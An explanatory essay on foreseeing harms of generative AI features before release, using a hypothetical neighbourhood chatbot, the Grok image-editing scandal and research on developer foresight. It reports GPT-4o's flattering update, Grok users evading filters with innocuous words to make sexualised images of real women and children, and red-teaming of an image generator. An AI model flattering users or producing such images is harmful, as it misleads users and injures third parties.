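# Anticipating the Harms of an AI Feature Before It Is Built, and Reaching a Decision

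## How an AI feature gets from idea to release

A generative AI feature is a part of a software product that produces new text, images or sound when a person asks for it. Examples include a chatbot in a banking app and a button that summarizes a long email thread. Companies develop these features in stages, spending more money and settling more questions at each. A team can ask at any stage who the feature might hurt, but acting on the answer costs much less at the beginning than near the end, which is the main practical reason to ask early.

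### The neighbourhood assistant

A hypothetical company runs an online message board for neighbourhoods, where residents post about lost cats, roadworks, street parties and good plumbers. A product manager proposes a chatbot, the neighbourhood assistant, that would summarise the posts and answer questions about local streets and people. Someone could ask it why Mill Lane is closed or who manages the allotment waiting list.

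The benefits are easy to see. A person who moved in last week can find in seconds what would otherwise take an evening of scrolling. A resident back from a fortnight away can catch up. People who struggle with long threads, or whose first language differs from their neighbours', can ask for a short version in plain words. Long-standing members of the board no longer have to explain the bin collections every month. The company hopes that people will open the app more often.

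The users are residents with an account, but the posts also describe many people without one, such as the plumber, the woman who runs the corner shop, a teenager who mows lawns, and the couple at number 14. The assistant would draw on what neighbours wrote about them.

The company would rent a language model from a provider because it doesn't have its own. A language model is software trained on a vast body of writing to generate text. For each question, the company's own software would look up the posts that seem relevant and send them to the model with the question, a step engineers call retrieval.

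### From idea to full release

*Assurance and approvals for agile delivery of digital services* (2026), from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), lists the stages that British government digital services go through: discovery, alpha, private beta, public beta and live. Many companies work through similar stages under other names, and plainer names are enough for a commercial AI feature.

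At the idea stage, someone has noticed a problem and has a possible fix in mind. On the message board, newcomers keep asking the same questions. A better search box or a pinned page of answers might work as well as a chatbot, and switching from one option to another takes only a conversation at this point.

**Concept.** The team writes down who the feature is for, what it does and which material it draws on, usually in a page or two with some sketches. The idea and concept stages together make up ideation, in which a team proposes and selects ideas before committing to build one. Choices at this stage look small and are easy to change. For example, whether the assistant answers questions about people, or only about streets and events, is one line in the document that anyone can delete. Six months later, a data pipeline, a test plan and a marketing page will depend on that line. *Developing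 an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) places designers' greatest influence at this stage for the same reason.

**Prototype.** A prototype is a rough version of a feature, or a convincing fake, that a team makes to learn something. British guidance on *Agile delivery* allows six to eight weeks for this stage, tells teams to test their riskiest assumptions, and warns them to expect to throw away the code and many of the ideas. The concept is settled for now but the code can still change, so a change takes weeks at most. *How to design for delivery in alpha* (2018), a post on the British government's design blog, says teams can fake parts they know are easy, such as notifications, but warns that a problem hidden in the prototype can be much harder to solve in the next stage, when deadlines are tighter and there is less room to change how the service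 works. A prototype of the neighbourhood assistant that ran on fifty tidy sample posts would hide many problems.

*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) notes that AI tools are also changing how product teams explore ideas and build prototypes. With a rented model, an engineer can probably build a passable assistant in an afternoon. The team may then be debating a concept that already has a working prototype.

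The end of this stage is the natural place to stop. In Wales, the Centre for Digital Public Services' *the phases of agile delivery* has teams work towards a clear decision on whether to proceed, and larger funding follows only after that decision. In New South Wales, Digital NSW's *Alpha phase* gives reasons for stopping: nobody needs the service, some constraint would keep it from meeting the need, or adapting another service would be better. These reasons all concern the service and its intended users, not other people such as the couple at number 14.

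**Test.** The team now combines the model, posts and screens and tests the whole feature. The engineers have already chosen a provider, decided how posts reach the model, and written the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question. Rewording the prompt takes minutes, but removing a whole class of posts or changing provider means redoing much of the engineering and then the tests. NISTA warns that the older "waterfall" method, in which a team sets detailed requirements first and tests with users near the end, can lead to costly rework and delay.

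In a **limited release**, a small group gets the real product. Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, to members of an early programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a user's own records, to selected American adults in May. Both teams collected feedback during this stage. A company can still withdraw a feature at this point without much public notice, but it has already paid for months of work and the first users have formed habits.

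At **full release**, anyone can use the feature. Teams keep changing it, sometimes daily, but by then the company has advertised it, and customers may have bought the product because of it. Later changes can't take back what users have already read, copied or passed on.

An AI feature generally gets harder to change as its launch approaches, but a team can still make some real changes on the morning of the launch because so much of the feature's behaviour depends on the prompt. By then, it is too late to reconsider which data the feature uses or whether to offer it.

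### What is particular to generative AI

The makers of an ordinary form or search box can list most of what people will enter and what will come back, but chatbot users can type anything and get a newly written reply each time. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who work on such products. One product was a chatbot for employees' questions, which had to give consistent answers across hundreds of thousands of unpredictable queries. Another turned conversations between doctors and patients into notes, where a single wrong word could reverse the meaning of a clinical report. Twelve of the 19 described starting with "vibe checks", in which they informally tried the product to get a feel for what it does.

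Most of these practitioners reached their model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. So the provider tests the model in general, and the team has to test the product, which includes the screens, the retrieval and the people using it. Published test scores help little with testing the product, and one interviewee called them "bordering on useless". When an answer is bad, teams often cannot tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model is at fault, which is the gap the study's title refers to.

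A feature built on a rented model can also change when nobody on the team has touched it. With an ordinary software library, a programmer picks a version and keeps it. But *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers of hosted models may alter the model, its safety rules or the systems around it while its address stays the same. In the paper's trial, one model wrote database code that passed every test, and the next day its code for the same task failed one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the trial ran only 25 prompts a few times each and the same prompt can give different answers within the hour.

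Better evidence comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), in which language models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. One model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in September 2025, and about €13,000 more a year later under the same model name. Its overall pattern of preferences had shifted by more than chance would explain, though Facchini could not tell why from the records. Facchini distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, for instance by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model, or to none. For example, in October 2026 Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to its successor. Google announced the change in a changelog, but the model's replies did not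 indicate the switch.

Customers have little control over when a provider changes or retires a model. Providers' stated notice before retiring a generally available model ranged from nothing to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider promised six months and gave three. None of the published contracts guaranteed a stable model.

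*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) identifies new prompts and new retrieval data as sources of change besides the provider. Either can alter a feature's behaviour with no visible change to the product's code. The neighbourhood assistant's retrieval data are the residents' posts, so part of what determines its answers changes every few minutes.

### Who takes part

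A product manager decides what goes into the feature and in what order, and their superiors judge them mainly by whether it launches on time and whether people use it. Engineers build the feature and earn credit for things that run and ship, and companies tend to put them on core model work first. Designers and user researchers work out what people need and how the screens should behave, and they succeed when people find the product easy to use. Digital NSW's *Agile roles and phases* lists mostly these roles for the prototype stage, along with an accessibility specialist.

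Legal and privacy staff usually work elsewhere in the organisation and join a team when it needs them. Their employer values them for preventing lawsuits and fines. Because they can point to statutes, they have a standing that others who urge caution lack. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that in surveys comparing privacy with fairness, transparency and other concerns, practitioners consistently ranked privacy highest.

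Responsible-AI staff look for harm to people and society, including harm that no law forbids. Until about 2022, volunteers mostly did this work. More recent studies describe engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts whose job titles include it. Their success is hard to define because they can't show a harm that never occurred. Some practitioners now have good documentation among their formal performance targets, which gives them some results they can show. But companies still often neglect the work when it competes with a launch.

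Deng and colleagues report that teams mostly consult end users after the core features are final, and often through a researcher who speaks for them. People who are not users, such as those at number 14, have no obvious way to take part. Privacy and responsible-AI staff come closest to representing them, but those staff rarely set the schedule.

### Four kinds of review

In everyday talk "review" can mean any of four activities, and a team that has done one may believe it has done another.

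| Activity | When it happens | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm brainstorming | During ideation | An idea in a few sentences | A list of who could be hurt, and how |
| Impact assessment | From the concept onwards, with revisions until release | A stated purpose, users and data | A document of likely benefits, risks and mitigations |
| Testing of a finished model | Once a model or product runs | A working system | Measurements and examples of failure |
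| Launch review | Before a limited or full release | The results of the earlier work | Permission, refusal or conditions |

Harm brainstorming is a structured session that produces a list of possible harms, which may be rough. An impact assessment is a documented study that weighs those harms and attaches mitigations, which are changes to the feature or its release that make a harm less likely or less severe. The assessment also covers uses beyond the intended purpose. Microsoft says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry that it asks its teams to consider "unsupported uses", meaning reasonably foreseeable uses that nobody designed or evaluated the system for.

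Testing finds specific problems that a meeting would probably miss. Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 first without safety filters, then with them, and then against prompts written to defeat them. In a final round on child safety, the testers noticed that the model could draw children even when the prompt didn't mention them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". They tightened the filter and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. But people running a test like this take the product for granted, and Microsoft's testers were not asking whether the company should offer an image generator.

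A launch review gathers these results and ends in a decision. The British government assesses its services after the prototype, before public beta and before they go fully live, and a service that fails does not appear on the government's website. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods only partly overlap and one operation may cover several features, but most launches evidently rely on the product team's own tests.

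The company also runs a deeper review when foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. It ran more than 450 of these reviews that year. Some of this work starts well before launch, so the rows of the table overlap in practice.

A launch ruling applies to the feature as it was on the day of the ruling. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire hosted models within twelve to eighteen months of general availability. The paper recommends treating a move to a new model as a new release and testing every prompt again. Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer write down in advance what the feature must and must not do, and hold back any update that fails. Holding back an update works only while the provider keeps the old version available. The neighbourhood assistant would therefore have to return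 to the test stage every year or so, on a date the provider chooses.

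## External, unintended and unforeseen consequences

"External" refers to who bears a product's effects, "unintended" to what its makers wanted, and "unforeseen" to what they expected. People who discuss harms often use the three words interchangeably, but one harm can be all of these or only one. The difference matters to a team that wants to know what it could have done.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

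Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it. Benefits can be externalities too, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. Arthur Pigou, who made the idea central to economics in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), used the example of woodland damaged by sparks from railway engines. The owner of the woods had no say in the fare that the railway and its passengers had agreed on.

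Suppose a feature brings its company and users benefits worth B, costs them C, and does harm worth E to everyone else. The company and its users gain overall whenever B is greater than C, but society gains only if B is greater than C + E. If B is between C and C + E, the feature does more harm than good but still looks like a success in the company's accounts. Fines and lawsuits can move part of E into C, usually some time after launch.

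Customer feedback doesn't pick up external consequences, because the people affected aren't customers. If someone asks the neighbourhood assistant when the couple at number 14 are usually out and gets a good answer, that person may well press the thumbs-up button. The couple can't rate the answer or cancel a subscription, and they may never learn that anyone asked.

An A/B test can miss the same harms. The company shows one version of a product to a random group of users and another version to the rest, then compares what the groups do. If half the residents get the assistant, the company might compare how often each half opens the app, which leaves out people without an account. Harm to account holders can also be counted against the wrong version. A resident with the assistant can use it to pry into the life of a neighbour without it. If the neighbour then stops using the board, the test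 counts the loss against the version without the assistant, and counts the prying as engagement. A company could avoid some of these problems by giving the assistant to whole neighbourhoods at a time and surveying non-users, but it would have to suspect the harm before it knew what to ask them.

### Merton on why people are surprised

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody expected. He noted that such results need not be bad and named five sources of them.

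The first is ignorance. Some outcomes depend on chance or on too many circumstances for anyone to predict. Merton also pointed out that people knowingly act on incomplete information because finding out more takes time and energy that they need for other things. Much of a product team's ignorance is of this second kind and takes little work to fix. For example, the team could find out whether residents mention their holidays by reading the message board for an hour.

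Error is different, because the person has the facts but reasons badly from them. Merton thought an especially common error was to assume that what worked before will work again. The board's moderators have removed spiteful posts for years, so the team might expect them to catch spiteful answers from the assistant too. But the assistant replies in private, where no moderator sees the answers.

Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider any other. For example, a team under orders to increase app openings by spring doesn't think of the couple at number 14, even though doing so would take very little effort.

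Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel that an action is their duty and so don't weigh its consequences. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally for religious reasons grew rich, and their wealth gradually made them less frugal. An engineer who believes on principle that information should be easy to find may never ask whether that should include information about a teenager who mows lawns.

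Finally, a public prediction can change the thing it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which helped prevent that outcome by encouraging them to organise. If the assistant warns everyone that Mill Lane will be jammed on Saturday, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. A summary that repeats a rumour about the corner shop closing might drive away enough customers to close it.

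Merton built this list from argument and historical examples. He didn't count cases, so the list doesn't show which source is most common. It does help a team choose a remedy, since more research corrects ignorance but does little when people would rather not know.

### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable

Merton wrote "unanticipated", but most later writers say "unintended". Frank de Zwart argued in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that this change of word hid an important class of effects, those that people expect and don't want but accept anyway. For example, the assistant's makers may know that it will sometimes confuse two residents with the same surname, and launch it even though they'd prefer that it didn't. These mix-ups are unintended but foreseen, so a company that says afterwards "we never wanted this" hasn't told the public whether it expected them.

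An effect is unforeseen if a particular team did not anticipate it. Calling it unforeseeable is a judgement that no reasonable team, with the knowledge, time and methods available, would have expected it. If nobody on the team thought of burglars, a burglary is unforeseen, but it is hardly unforeseeable, given how often people hear that they shouldn't announce their holidays online. An unforeseeable effect will normally be unforeseen, and an unforeseen effect is always unintended, but an unintended effect may have been foreseen, and an unforeseen one may have been foreseeable.

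Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how detailed the prediction must be. A team can often predict the kind of harm without knowing who will be harmed, when, or how many cases there will be. To decide whether to build something, it mostly needs to know the kind of harm and roughly how large it would be.

### Three routes to harm

Foreseeable misuse is use that the makers don't want but that a reasonable team could have predicted. For example, a man whose former partner has moved to the area might ask the assistant which street she lives on. The team can limit who may ask such questions, leave out the data needed to answer them, or have the assistant refuse them.

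Normal use can also cause harm, even when nobody breaks a rule. For example, a newcomer asks for a reliable plumber, and the assistant repeats a three-year-old complaint that the plumber settled the week it was made. OpenAI's GPT-4o harmed its users through normal use when a 2025 update made it excessively flattering. Filters for bad actors can't prevent this kind of harm, so the team has to change what the feature does for everybody.

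Cumulative effects are harder to spot because no single use causes them. Each resident who asks the assistant about bin day saves a neighbour the trouble of answering. After a year, people may have stopped answering one another, and the assistant may have little new to summarise. A team can only catch such an effect if it decides in advance what to measure over months, such as how many residents still reply to a stranger's post.

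### Sorting harms by kind

A classification of harms helps a team notice kinds it would otherwise miss. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) draws on a review of computing research to sort harms into five types by what happens to people. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, and allocative harms deprive people of money, work or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms damage people's relationships, privacy or safety, and social system harms affect communities and institutions.

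*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) groups harms mainly by where they arise. Its categories are pre-deployment harms, direct output harms, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and downstream application harms, which follow when people rely on a model for things like high-stakes decisions or schoolwork. The table applies both schemes to the neighbourhood assistant.

| Kind of harm (Shelby and colleagues) | Possible case | Who bears it | Family in Chen and colleagues |
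|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Summaries mention one estate only in connection with crime | People who live there | Direct output |
| Allocative | A landlord rejects an applicant over an old quarrel on the board | The applicant | Downstream application |
| Quality of service | The assistant misreads posts in non-standard English | Residents who write that way | Direct output |
| Interpersonal | Someone works out when a house is empty | The couple at number 14 | Misuse |
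| Social system | Residents stop answering one another | The neighbourhood | Societal and systemic |

Only the residents in the quality-of-service row are sure to be users, who could complain through the app. The table has no row for the pre-deployment family, which covers harms such as the energy used in training and the pay of the workers who label data. Much of that harm has already happened by the time a company rents a finished model, though the company can still choose a different provider.

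The 2023 scheme is probably better for a first session because it makes people ask who gets hurt. The later scheme, by Chen and colleagues, is more useful for working out who could prevent a harm, but it covers only text models, and the clearest recent case of harm to third parties involved pictures.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and offered to users of the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the fullest account of what happened. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. From March 2025, people on X could ask the @Grok account to make a picture, and about a month later they could also ask it to alter an existing one. In July, xAI introduced a new image model that kept faces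 more recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

The button led to Grok's own website, where a result stayed private unless the user shared it. The @Grok account posted its results in the public thread, and most of the reported abuse happened there. Users asked the account to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some got past the filters with innocent-sounding words such as "floss".

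Most of the people in these pictures were women. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a nonprofit, studied images from the last week of December and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women. About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. The abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them, so a person could become a target without posting anything on X.

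#### How many images

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It sampled 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling that share up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December gives about 3 million. The same method gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children, but that figure must be based on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction.

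The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gave a separate, deliberately cautious estimate that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center's estimate was higher partly because it also included men and children and covered two more days.

Neither total is a count of victims, because the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts and did not establish who had consented, a limit mentioned in Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Some commentators have since presented the numbers as more certain than they are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents an estimate as a minimum and replaces the researchers' label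 with a legal category. The Canadian regulator took no position on the volume. Even if only one in ten of the Center's 3 million images were non-consensual, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

#### The companies' response

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the problem on 28 December and began a crisis procedure that day. In early January the @Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 8 January xAI blocked the account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image tools to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible.

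X later said that violations had fallen by about half, but did not give a baseline. Both companies maintained that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. In July 2026 xAI acted on that view by suing a man who had used Grok to make such images, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026).

#### What regulators have found

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada ruled in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law. It found that they had used people's images without valid consent, for a purpose no reasonable person would think appropriate, and had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures. The office told them to suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the tool running, but accepted the other recommendations,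 including a yearly outside audit. In a news release about the case, the office called for privacy laws that would let it fine companies and issue orders.

Other cases remain open. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, began investigating X in January 2026, narrowed the investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content, and has made no findings on those duties (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission is also still investigating. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures took effect at the start of December 2026.

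#### Which of the notions fits

The harm was external because the women had neither made the image tool nor asked it for anything, though many of them had accounts on X. The tool's usage figures would not have shown the harm. According to Dupré, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, praised a jump in X's user growth while the harm was going on.

The companies say they never meant Grok to produce such images. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November 2026, allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) covers a related claim about one of Grok's settings. No court has ruled on these allegations. If managers expected the images and tolerated them for the sake of growth, the harm would belong to de Zwart's class of effects that people foresee and accept but don't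 aim at.

xAI had foreseen this kind of harm, but not its scale. Before the scandal, it had carried out a privacy impact assessment of Grok, in which its staff wrote that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. The company's rules for users already banned pornographic depictions of real people, which also suggests it had thought of the possibility. But its staff pictured occasional bad actors, whom the company could identify by their accounts and shut out, and did not consider that a great many users might do it at once. They rated the risk "low" because of the existing safeguards. In Merton's terms this looks more like error than ignorance, and the lawsuits in effect claim that immediate interest also played a part.

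X made a similar judgement in its reports to the EU, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

The companies describe what happened as misuse by "adversarial users". That fits the definition of foreseeable misuse, and Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the Canadian ruling to mean that companies may be held responsible for misuse of that kind. However, the word "misuse" can wrongly suggest that this was a small share of the activity. Sexualised pictures made up between two fifths and two thirds of everything Grok posted in those days, depending on the estimate, so for a while this was one of the feature's main uses.

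A reasonable team could also have foreseen much of the scale from the design. The tool worked on photographs of strangers and kept their faces recognisable. It was open to anyone with an account, and every result posted by @Grok showed other users what to ask for. A team could have questioned all of these choices at the concept stage. The Canadian regulator concluded that safeguards built in before launch could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost, although it published no cost figures.

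xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately. It explained to the regulator that the account involved no new processing of data and was only another way to reach functions that already existed. The makers of the neighbourhood assistant could say exactly the same, since every post it would draw on is already on the board.

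## How much can be foreseen before anything is built

A team that looks for harms at the idea stage assumes that it can recognise some of them that early, that changes are easier to make then than later, and that it will act on what it learns.

At least some harms can be foreseen before a feature is built. Most new features resemble something people already use, and burglars, stalkers and gossips want much the same things from a chatbot as they wanted from a search engine. xAI foresaw the kind of harm that Grok's image tools caused, but not its scale, which is usually harder to predict.

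Changing a feature takes less engineering work before it is built. But an early change can also remove benefits, and those are lost whether or not the harm would ever have happened. If the makers of a neighbourhood assistant stop it from answering questions about people, users can't find out when number 14 is empty, but they also can't find out who runs the allotment waiting list.

The third is the shakiest. Researchers and designers generally say that harm matters, and far fewer report doing anything about it in advance.

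### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the best-known objection to early control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". At the concept stage, for example, the neighbourhood company can leave people out of the assistant by deleting a line, but it has no evidence that anyone would misuse the answers. Two years later it may have many complaints, but also a contract with a model provider and thousands of residents who rely on the feature.

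*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates the dilemma into assumptions about time, knowledge and power. All three look weaker for a single feature than for something like nuclear energy. A company can withdraw a feature from its own app more easily than a country can close its power stations. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that knowledge of similar past decisions may be enough to avoid a big mistake, even when nobody knows how the new technology will work in practice. The neighbourhood company already has some of this knowledge from years of its own moderation records and from the public failures of other companies' chatbots.

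The dilemma is still serious for cumulative effects. If residents gradually stop answering one another, the company will not be able to predict from earlier records how far this will go, and even after two years it may be hard to tell whether the assistant caused it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than in Collingridge's version, and notes that other scholars have emphasized uncertainty more than the order of events.

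Collingridge proposed several ways round his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He favoured keeping other options open so that nobody depends on a single technology, choosing designs that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and making decisions that people can correct later. The neighbourhood company could apply these ideas without predicting which harm will occur. It could maintain its ordinary search box so that residents can still search if it drops the assistant, and it could make the assistant link to the original posts so that readers can catch a bad summary.

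### Learning by release

One could even argue that the team should release the feature to a few people to find out what harm it does. Many of the guesses made in a meeting will be wrong, and some will lead the team to stop or weaken a feature that would have hurt nobody and would have helped newcomers and slow readers.

There is good evidence that people miss problems until a product is in use. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their research. One of them, a doctoral student working on language software, called it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" without seeing a product in the real world. The student's group had put a demonstration online expecting little interest, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

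OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotions, prompted by a flirtatious new voice mode, produced a surprise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the study in a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, and the people who fared worst on average were those who used the chatbot most. A meeting held to anticipate harms before the voice mode was built would probably have spent most of its time on the voice.

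OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it can't predict every issue, and that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and learn what matters to users.

Learning from a trial can harm people who aren't taking part in it. A trial limits how many people use a feature, but not how many people it affects. If 200 residents try the neighbourhood assistant, they can ask about everybody who appears on the board, including the couple at number 14, who would be part of the experiment without having agreed to it.

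A company may put off a change that is worth making early if the damage would fall on outsiders. Let k be the cost of an effective change at the concept stage, K the cost of making it after release, p the chance that the harm occurs, and D the damage people suffer before the company fixes it. Waiting costs p(K + D) on average, so the early change is worth making if k is less than that. But if D falls on outsiders, the company may leave it out and compare k with pK. Suppose the change costs £10,000 now or £50,000 later, the chance of harm is one in ten, and the damage to outsiders would be £200,000. Waiting costs the company £5,000 on average, so it waits, even though the average cost is £25,000 when the damage to outsiders is included.

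A small trial can also miss a rare harm altogether. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to 560,000 people, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused their condition. At that rate, a random group of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including no such cases, and a trial would need more than 4,000 people for a 95% chance of including even one. The trial's organisers would also have to be looking for these signs. At the time of the 2025 trouble, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

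A limited release is a good way to learn about a feature's common effects on users if someone decides beforehand what to look for, but it is poorly suited to discovering whether strangers will use the feature to hurt third parties. To test for such misuse, the neighbourhood company could build a test board from invented posts, or use real posts whose authors and subjects had agreed to their use.

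### How makers imagine harm

All 20 computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They worked at ten North American universities, and nine of the scientists had released something to the public. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on the subject, and four said they spent none. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although under American rules those boards are supposed to consider risks to research participants, not to society at large.

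Experience influenced decisions more than principle did. Eighteen of the 20 academics interviewed had seen their own work produce unintended consequences, and 13 described changing later decisions as a result. Some adjusted a project, some brought in experts, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. At least one decision came from foresight, when a doctoral student's supervisor rejected an idea because people could misuse it. The evidence is self-reported, from interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, and academics don't face a product team's launch dates. But modesty is unlikely to explain the gap between what they valued and what they did.

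*Bright and Dark Imagining*, a study by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues in the *Academy of Management Journal*, examines what makes people think about harm. In 2018 and 2019, the researchers interviewed 64 people developing AI and five executives for about an hour each. They found that surprises during the work prompted people to imagine the future, and that the kind of surprise affected what they imagined.

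Surprises in the technical work tended to produce what the researchers call bright imagining. One developer built a network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and found that it had also sorted the drugs into groups, which no one had asked for. People who had such surprises often described AI as a kind of magic and pictured its benefits. They did not deny that AI could do harm, but they thought of the harm as far in the future and left regulators or ethicists to deal with it. Some also set themselves general rules, such as refusing military work.

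Dark imagining usually began when people met users or talked to someone outside their field. An engineer working on a healthcare robot saw fear in the eyes of the people testing it, and afterwards cared more about making it easy to live with than making it accurate. People who imagined this way tended to take responsibility themselves and build limits into the product. Another developer made a game-design program wait for human artists so that it could not replace them.

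About half the developers leaned towards bright imagining and about 30% towards dark, though most did some of both. Technical surprises happened all the time. Surprises from outside were rarer and often came late in a project, when someone tested the product on people, which is a problem for anyone who wants foresight at the idea stage. But some of the encounters that changed developers' minds didn't require a product. One developer had talked to a sociologist, and another had read Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. A team could arrange similar encounters before building anything, although the researchers didn't test whether arranged encounters have the same effect. They also didn't measure whether dark imagining led to less harm.

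Pang and Reinecke (2023) argue in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* that if anticipating harm takes imagination, methods that help people have ideas might help with it too. They point to experiments in which well-timed examples, templates and instructions helped people generate more or better ideas, and suggest collecting past incidents and sorting them by kind for developers to browse. The proposal is plausible, but it comes from a short position paper with no new data. The experiments it cites concerned ordinary creative tasks, and methods that help with those may not help developers predict who will abuse a feature.

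Namer and Joines (2025), in *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm*, surveyed American designers of consumer products online in May and June 2023, all with at least three years' experience. Of the 96, 39 were confident that they could identify potential harm in their work and 20 were not. Extreme confidence was most common in the least experienced group. Yet 50 said that their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never, and four said that their teams discussed them daily.

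When asked what stood in the way, 65 respondents chose conflicting goals or priorities, 61 a lack of time or resources, and 57 a lack of knowledge or training. Seventy wanted tools or checklists, although Namer had earlier found 87 published methods for ethical design. This suggests that another tool or checklist would solve only part of the problem. One designer described having to weigh the consequences of letting something go against "the personal cost of speaking up".

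The sample was small and probably overrepresents designers who care about the subject, because participants volunteered through professional groups and social media. Namer and Joines also asked how confident the designers were, not how often they were right.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This makes it hard to test people's foresight by taking harms that happened and asking whether the makers should have seen them coming.

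Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some readers got only the background, while others also read one of several endings. People tended to rate the ending they had read as more likely than readers without an ending did. In a second experiment, they did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they didn't know the ending.

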